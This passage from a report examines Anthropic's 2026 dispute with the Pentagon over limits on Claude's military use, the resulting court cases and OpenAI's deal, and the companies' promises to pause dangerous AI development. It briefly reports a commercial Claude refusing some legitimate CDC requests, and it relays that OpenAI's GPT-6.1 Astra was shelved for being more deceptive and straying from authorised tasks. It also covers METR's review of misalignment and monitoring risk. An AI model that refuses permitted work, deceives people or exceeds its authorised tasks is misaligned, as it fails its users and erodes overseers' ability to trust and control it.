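Only the contract enforced these limits. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored the risk of requests, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the contract worth up to $200 million.

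In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

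Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later observed that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

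Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. (In the same week the company weakened a separate promise, about when it would stop developing dangerous models.)

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

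Michael completed a four-page risk memo afterwards, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Lin dates this order to 5 March, while the appeals court dated it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

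### What the armed forces did with Claude

Three appeals judges wrote in April that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, though details are scarce. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes their order.

The best-documented case is the American operation of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael complained in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny reports that press reports in the court record name the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. It is reasonably clear,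 then, that Claude had some part in an operation abroad, probably this one, but what it contributed is not public.

The evidence on the war with Iran is weaker. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military confirmed using AI there and said humans made the final decisions. But "advanced AI tools" could describe several companies' products. Hegseth had required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, so officers could well have used Claude against Iran, but the confirmation does not establish that they did.

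Nothing in these accounts suggests that the armed forces crossed either of Anthropic's limits. Capturing a foreign president is not mass surveillance of Americans, and no weapon used in the operation is known to have chosen its own targets. Lin also found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use its executive asked about.

### Who decides in a doubtful case

A commander who builds a plan around an AI model needs to know that the model will work when the plan is carried out. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's later opinion, describing the danger as models "shutting down unexpectedly and thus causing important military operations to fail".

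The Pentagon could point to a real example from 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but even a minor refusal could kill people in a battle. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If he remembered correctly, an officer under attack might have had to wait for a company executive to decide.

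The limits would also have needed interpretation. Whether a system that shoots down incoming drones without human approval counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" might depend on whether anyone is aboard the aircraft it fires at. Officers would not want to settle that question with a supplier during an attack.

Supporters of the Pentagon add that a company that supplies the armed forces has less freedom than one that does not. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

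Anthropic replied that it knew its product's limits, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also wrote that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

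Anthropic's argument about weapons is better than its argument about surveillance. A manufacturer usually knows how its product fails, and a warning from the people who trained the model deserves attention even from officers who test it themselves. But a more reliable model would remove this objection. The surveillance argument depends partly on reliability but mostly on rights. Thayer's side can fairly say that Congress should change surveillance law if it is out of date, but in the meantime a company does not have to sell its product for a use it considers wrong.

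NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would hardly have restricted the Pentagon, and Anthropic would have risked little by trusting it. The two sides could not agree on who would decide doubtful cases. That disagreement is a good reason for a customer to change supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but it does not by itself justify calling the supplier a threat to national security.

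### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Congress passed the older one after 2010 hearings on the security of military technology. It concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, because it concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

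Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation under the older law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. But on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges found that the harm of interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI "during an active military conflict" outweighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

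Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the older law was aimed at covert acts such as hacking, and that arguing openly over contract terms was not such an act. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence.

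The government's lawyers fell back on the argument that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them like ordinary hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Judge Lin pointed out that this applies to every AI supplier. Anthropic differed only in that officials said they no longer trusted it, and the reasons they gave included its criticism of them in the press. She concluded that they had punished the company for its speech, violating the First Amendment.

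The government's later actions made its fear harder to believe. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the 2018 law, by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had said it could not switch Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber".

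The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying the law was never meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

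The judges did not divide simply by party. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin, but President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

Henderson has the better argument about what the 2018 law means. The majority can argue that Congress wanted to cover more people because it chose "any person" where the older law has "adversary", but that does not make every act a threat. Most software suppliers control how their products work and enforce their licences. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint, though CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

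The two courts disagree less about the law than the results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower definition. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, and the evidence partly supports each of them. In support of the appeals court, Hegseth had threatened on 24 February to impose the designation if Anthropic refused the contract term, and Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without being punished. But the refusal does not explain why Hegseth told every military contractor to stop even unrelated business with Anthropic, an order his own lawyers later conceded had no legal basis. The refusal probably led to Claude's removal from Pentagon systems, and anger at Anthropic's public criticism probably made the punishment so broad.

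According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

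Until then the designation under the 2018 law stands. It keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defence work, and its effects may spread further. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but its figures came from after Lin had blocked most of the measures.

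### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government punished Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company named three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

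| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, as published |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad, apart from the uses it bars | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
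| Where the model runs | Anthropic hands it over and cannot reach it afterwards | Only in the cloud, not on devices in the field |
| Technical checks | A monitor that cannot block requests, with results Anthropic cannot see | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

The weapons clause forbids only what other rules already forbid. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over some weapon, and no law required it, the clause would apparently no longer cover that weapon. OpenAI denies this, saying the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not matter. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for one policy, a 2023 directive that requires the Pentagon to test autonomous weapons rigorously before using them, but the requirement of human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department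 policy" without a date. The contract's limit on automated decisions has the same weakness, because it reserves for humans only the decisions that existing rules reserve for them.

On surveillance, the first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could still allow extensive monitoring under some constraint. A much stronger amendment, announced on 2 March, prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI says the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement.

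The amended clause still covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. It may not cover one of Amodei's worries, that a model would gather more information about Americans than anyone had asked it to.

OpenAI considers cloud-only deployment its main protection against autonomous weapons, because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This restriction makes such a weapon less practical, since an enemy can jam a drone's connection. But it does not rule one out, because a drone with a working connection could take its targets from a model in a distant data centre.

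OpenAI was partly right to criticize Anthropic and other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. Lin's account confirms that Anthropic could neither enforce its limits technically nor see whether the Pentagon respected them. Filters and staff with security clearances could enforce limits better than an unmonitored promise. OpenAI can also end its contract if the government breaks it, though that would be a drastic step while its customer is at war.

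These safeguards make the Pentagon's case against Anthropic look odd. A supplier that runs a model on cloud servers and can update its filters has more power to interrupt a military operation than one that hands the model over and cannot touch it again. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI having that power on the same day it announced that Anthropic was a risk. Its best answer is that OpenAI has less reason to interfere because it agreed to allow all lawful purposes. That answer depends on the company's motives, which the appeals court later held to be irrelevant under the 2018 law.

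In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He wrote the memo on the day his company lost the Pentagon's business to a competitor, so it is weak evidence about the agreement. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every laboratory the same terms.

### What outsiders can check

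The lawsuits made Anthropic's side of the dispute unusually easy to check. The government filed its record in open court, including months of emails between Amodei and Michael, so anyone can confirm which limits Anthropic kept and when it refused to drop them. Nobody outside the government can confirm whether officers obeyed those limits while using Claude, and even Anthropic could not see their requests.

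OpenAI is better able to notice a breach, but the public has to rely on its account. It has published only selected clauses, so readers cannot tell whether the rest of the contract qualifies them. It also did not explain in that announcement what its filters block or who decides if its staff and a commander disagree about a request.

The Intercept has had to sue to obtain contracts of this kind and has only partly succeeded. A complete contract would settle some arguments about wording, but it would not show how the armed forces use a model on a secret network.

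### Did the limit hold?

Anthropic kept its red line when the government threatened it, refusing to drop either limit and accepting a heavy penalty it had been warned about two days earlier. Few of the scientists and companies that have made such promises have faced such a direct test. But the line was narrow, because Anthropic had already agreed to give up most of its other restrictions, and the two it kept did not protect foreigners from surveillance or stop officers from using Claude to help plan an attack.

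It is not known whether anyone bypassed the line. The Pentagon found suppliers that would permit "all lawful" uses, but no public evidence shows that the armed forces have actually used another company's model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. If they do, Anthropic will have done little more than keep its own product out of it. Hegseth told Amodei as much in February, when he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

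Anthropic was harder to replace than Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos, but easier to replace than Apple in its dispute with the FBI. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude, and other parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's Mythos.

The refusal may have helped other companies bargain. Three days after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI published a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, which the Pentagon had accepted, though nobody has shown that Anthropic's stand was the reason. But other suppliers, including Google, also saw that they could be penalized for insisting on limits. If the appeals court's ruling survives, a company with firm objections may be safer never selling to the Pentagon than selling with conditions, because the penalty fell on a supplier whose product the armed forces already relied on.

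## Promises to stop if an AI system becomes too dangerous

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon concerned what a customer could do with a finished model. AI companies have also promised to stop training a model or hold back its release if it becomes dangerous before they can make it safe. A company making such a promise specifies a capability threshold, the safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold, and what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready.

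In the pauses of 2026, companies stopped after something had alarmed them. With these promises, a company commits to stopping years ahead. The promise is easy to make then, but it becomes hard to keep if a model crosses the threshold before its safeguards are ready and a rival is about to release something similar.

### How one threshold works

Biological weapons are the most developed example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model that crossed it needed two kinds of safeguard. One had to stop users from getting that help, and the other had to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the model's weights. The procedure ran as follows:

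1. Anthropic tests the model. If it cannot show that the model falls well short of the threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it.
2. It puts both safeguards in place before releasing the model.
3. If they are not ready, it may use temporary measures that protect equally well, such as blocking the model's answers on the subject.
4. If it has no adequate temporary measures, it withdraws the model from use, or deletes the weights if the problem is theft.
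5. It pauses training of any equally capable model until its security is good enough.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on these safeguards without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not prove that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

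The promise worked in this case, in that Anthropic built safeguards it might otherwise have neglected. But the safeguards were ready in time and, by Anthropic's own account, their cost was reasonable, so the company never had to choose between keeping its promise and proceeding with its next model.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of this policy in September 2023, loosely modelling it on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures were inadequate for their abilities. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

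Anthropic's policy allowed a narrow exception. The company could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state's reckless AI development threatened imminent global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Ordinary competition did not qualify. The company wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do the same. However, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, provided Anthropic published the change first.

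Anthropic presented its promise to pause as a firm commitment. When it launched the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, it said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

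### The changes of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic still described the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it had widened the clause that could release it from that commitment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger, a kind of reasoning it had rejected in 2023. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

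Anthropic also reviewed its first year and openly admitted some minor lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Part of its response was to relax the rule by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six.

Anthropic made two more changes in 2025, shortly before it first applied the stronger safeguards. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before it reached the level below. In May it stopped requiring its security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a public model into helping. That argument is plausible, but a company that writes its own standard can lower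 the standard just before having to meet it.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic had set at least one of the accompanying goals by 19 February, so the ultimatum did not prompt the rewrite.

The company no longer promised to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It divided its safeguards into those it would adopt whatever its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The table summarises three of the current thresholds.

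| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the safeguards it introduced in 2025 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on the likeliest threats | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with security that can resist hackers working for states |
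| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Pursue ambitious security projects, monitor its own AI development and publish the results with outside review | Make a strong case that neither foreign states, nor its own staff, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". The reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are and explain why it is going ahead with them.

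Anthropic has met some of the goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding such flaws, and Anthropic itself judged that it did.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February the company said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the requirement and set a higher threshold. Anthropic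 did address the danger in a published report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Appendix A describes three scenarios. The first two concern only "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

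- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that case. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
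- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do so but does not promise to delay.

Anthropic therefore promises a delay only for a highly capable model, and only if the company is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are demonstrably careful. It promises no delay if even one close rival is careless, or merely secretive, because Anthropic would then lack evidence that the rival is careful. This gap covers the most likely situation, a close race, which is also where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger. Even when Anthropic is clearly ahead, the delay can last no longer than its lead.

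The appendix also contains no promise of a delay for a model that is good at designing germs but cannot automate AI research. Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards on such a model, but Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not provide them.

In July Anthropic also clarified that steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. But this makes the promise harder to trigger, because AI could take over much of the research while other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

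Anthropic can still stop in other cases and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The pause was voluntary, and Appendix A does not oblige the company to repeat it.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

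This is the rival-state argument applied to companies, so it holds only if Anthropic stays more careful than its rivals. One objection is that a company that matches careless rivals' speed to keep up is no longer more careful than they are.

Every company can also make this argument. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would make only a small difference, so none stops, though together they could remove the whole risk. Anthropic wrote its 2023 footnote to prevent this reasoning, which the company feared would lead to a "race to the bottom".

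Anthropic replies that its own restraint cannot solve such a problem and that only governments can. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but argue that by this logic Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. In November 2026, nine months after the company withdrew its promise, Amodei proposed laws to control the pace of AI.

The company's other argument is more practical. Its old policy implied that future models would need protection from the most capable state hackers. RAND, an American research organisation, has concluded that the highest level of such security is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A promise that depended on reaching that level might have stopped Anthropic for years. But the company had said it would stop if it had a model that nobody could yet protect.

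Anthropic also may not have needed to drop the promise completely. It could have promised to pause for a limited time, long enough to warn governments and let others respond. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted collective action. Defenders of the change reply that a company stopping alone might look alarmist and lose investors and staff to competitors. Anthropic's delays in late 2026 suggest that it can withstand at least a short stop.

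### Had the policy ever been binding?

The harshest criticism was about trust. Critics said Anthropic employees had for years told outsiders that the policy bound the company, and had urged them to hold the company to account. Some said people had chosen jobs partly because they believed this. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

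Defenders answer that Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and that the first attempt at a new kind of rule was bound to need large changes. They say the policy was meant mainly to spur safety work and give legislators something to build on, and that a voluntary pause was never the central aim.

They also argue that rigid promises were producing bad decisions. If a company must stop work or pay for very expensive safeguards once it decides that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a reason to decide that the model hasn't. The public then gets a misleading picture of the risk. Strict rules can also lead staff to use the safeguard named in the policy when another would reduce the danger more.

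Instead of dropping its promise to stop, Anthropic could have addressed the incentive to misjudge a threshold by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed it. That would have been difficult in 2023, when few organisations could do the work, but it is more practical now that external evaluators work inside the company.

Anthropic withdrew its promise rather than breaking it. It announced the change, explained why, and had not acknowledged having any model that would have required it to stop under the old policy. The 2023 text supports the critics' view of how firm the promise was, but it also supports Anthropic's right to amend it, which is why outsiders should never have relied on the promise so heavily. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the new policy, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not follow.

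### Release clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical" and requires safeguards for each level. If another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

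OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, which let a rival's expected progress count and did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of that rival on safety. But if a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI would need very few to stay ahead of it. A single downloadable model at the High level, whose safeguards users can remove, might be enough to let OpenAI use its clause.

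Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This clause can apply even if rivals do nothing new. Google had in effect taken this position a year before Anthropic did, but attracted less anger, probably because it had never made so firm a promise.

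### The model OpenAI shelved

The best evidence that a company will hold back a finished model in a close race came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

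OpenAI gave up a major release even though Anthropic and Google were close behind, and it didn't wait for them to do the same. It was still among the leaders when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This counts against the claim that competition makes such restraint impossible.

But the delay was short, and OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests. The delay also partly served OpenAI's business interests, since customers do not want a model that deceives them and wanders off its task. A harder case would be a model that works well for customers but is dangerous to everyone else.

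### Scores for the promises of 2023 and 2024

While companies were developing these policies, they also made promises to governments. In July 2023 leading AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights, but none was a promise to stop. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on these commitments, using only what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

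This study's results mean that, for most companies, the public could not tell whether they were keeping this commitment. A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because a firm with excellent security that says nothing about it scores the same as a firm with none. Firms also have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further, promising to publish frameworks that defined intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that followed against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures kill people. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. These scores measure the quality of the written plans, not whether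 companies follow them, although vague wording makes a plan hard to break.

In 2025 Anthropic said its policy helped it meet the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0 of that policy is hard to reconcile with them, because the company no longer promises to hold back if its rivals do not. If Anthropic followed its rivals in releasing a model whose risks it considered intolerable, it would break its Seoul promise unless it had withdrawn from it first.

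### The Accord and the outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

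The Accord's signatories are for now bound only "morally", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These accounts describe ways of checking a company's work but mention no level of danger at which it must stop. The Accord may still help, because a promise to stop does little if nobody outside the company can tell when it should stop.

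Embedded evaluators could help with that. They are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei writes that Anthropic adopted the idea voluntarily and that the Accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. In October 2026 Anthropic gave such access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and helped devise the first policies of this kind. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other groups, but it can also ask them to delay publication.

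On 20 October, METR, an outside group, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

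If tests cannot detect that a model has become dangerous, a company that promised to stop at a threshold can cross it unknowingly and sincerely claim to have kept its word. METR also came to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Yet Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

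### Laws that make companies follow their frameworks

California has gone beyond voluntary promises. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. New York and the European Union have also adopted rules requiring such frameworks.

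SB 53 makes a company's published plan enforceable in court, but the company still writes the plan. The law does not set a threshold at which training must stop. A developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum fine is small for the largest developers, which the law defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can thus make its most ambitious promises only in a document it treats as voluntary. Legislators could prevent this by setting the thresholds themselves and requiring every developer to stop at them. That would also address Anthropic's complaint that stopping alone would put a careful company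 at too great a disadvantage, at least against competitors subject to the law.
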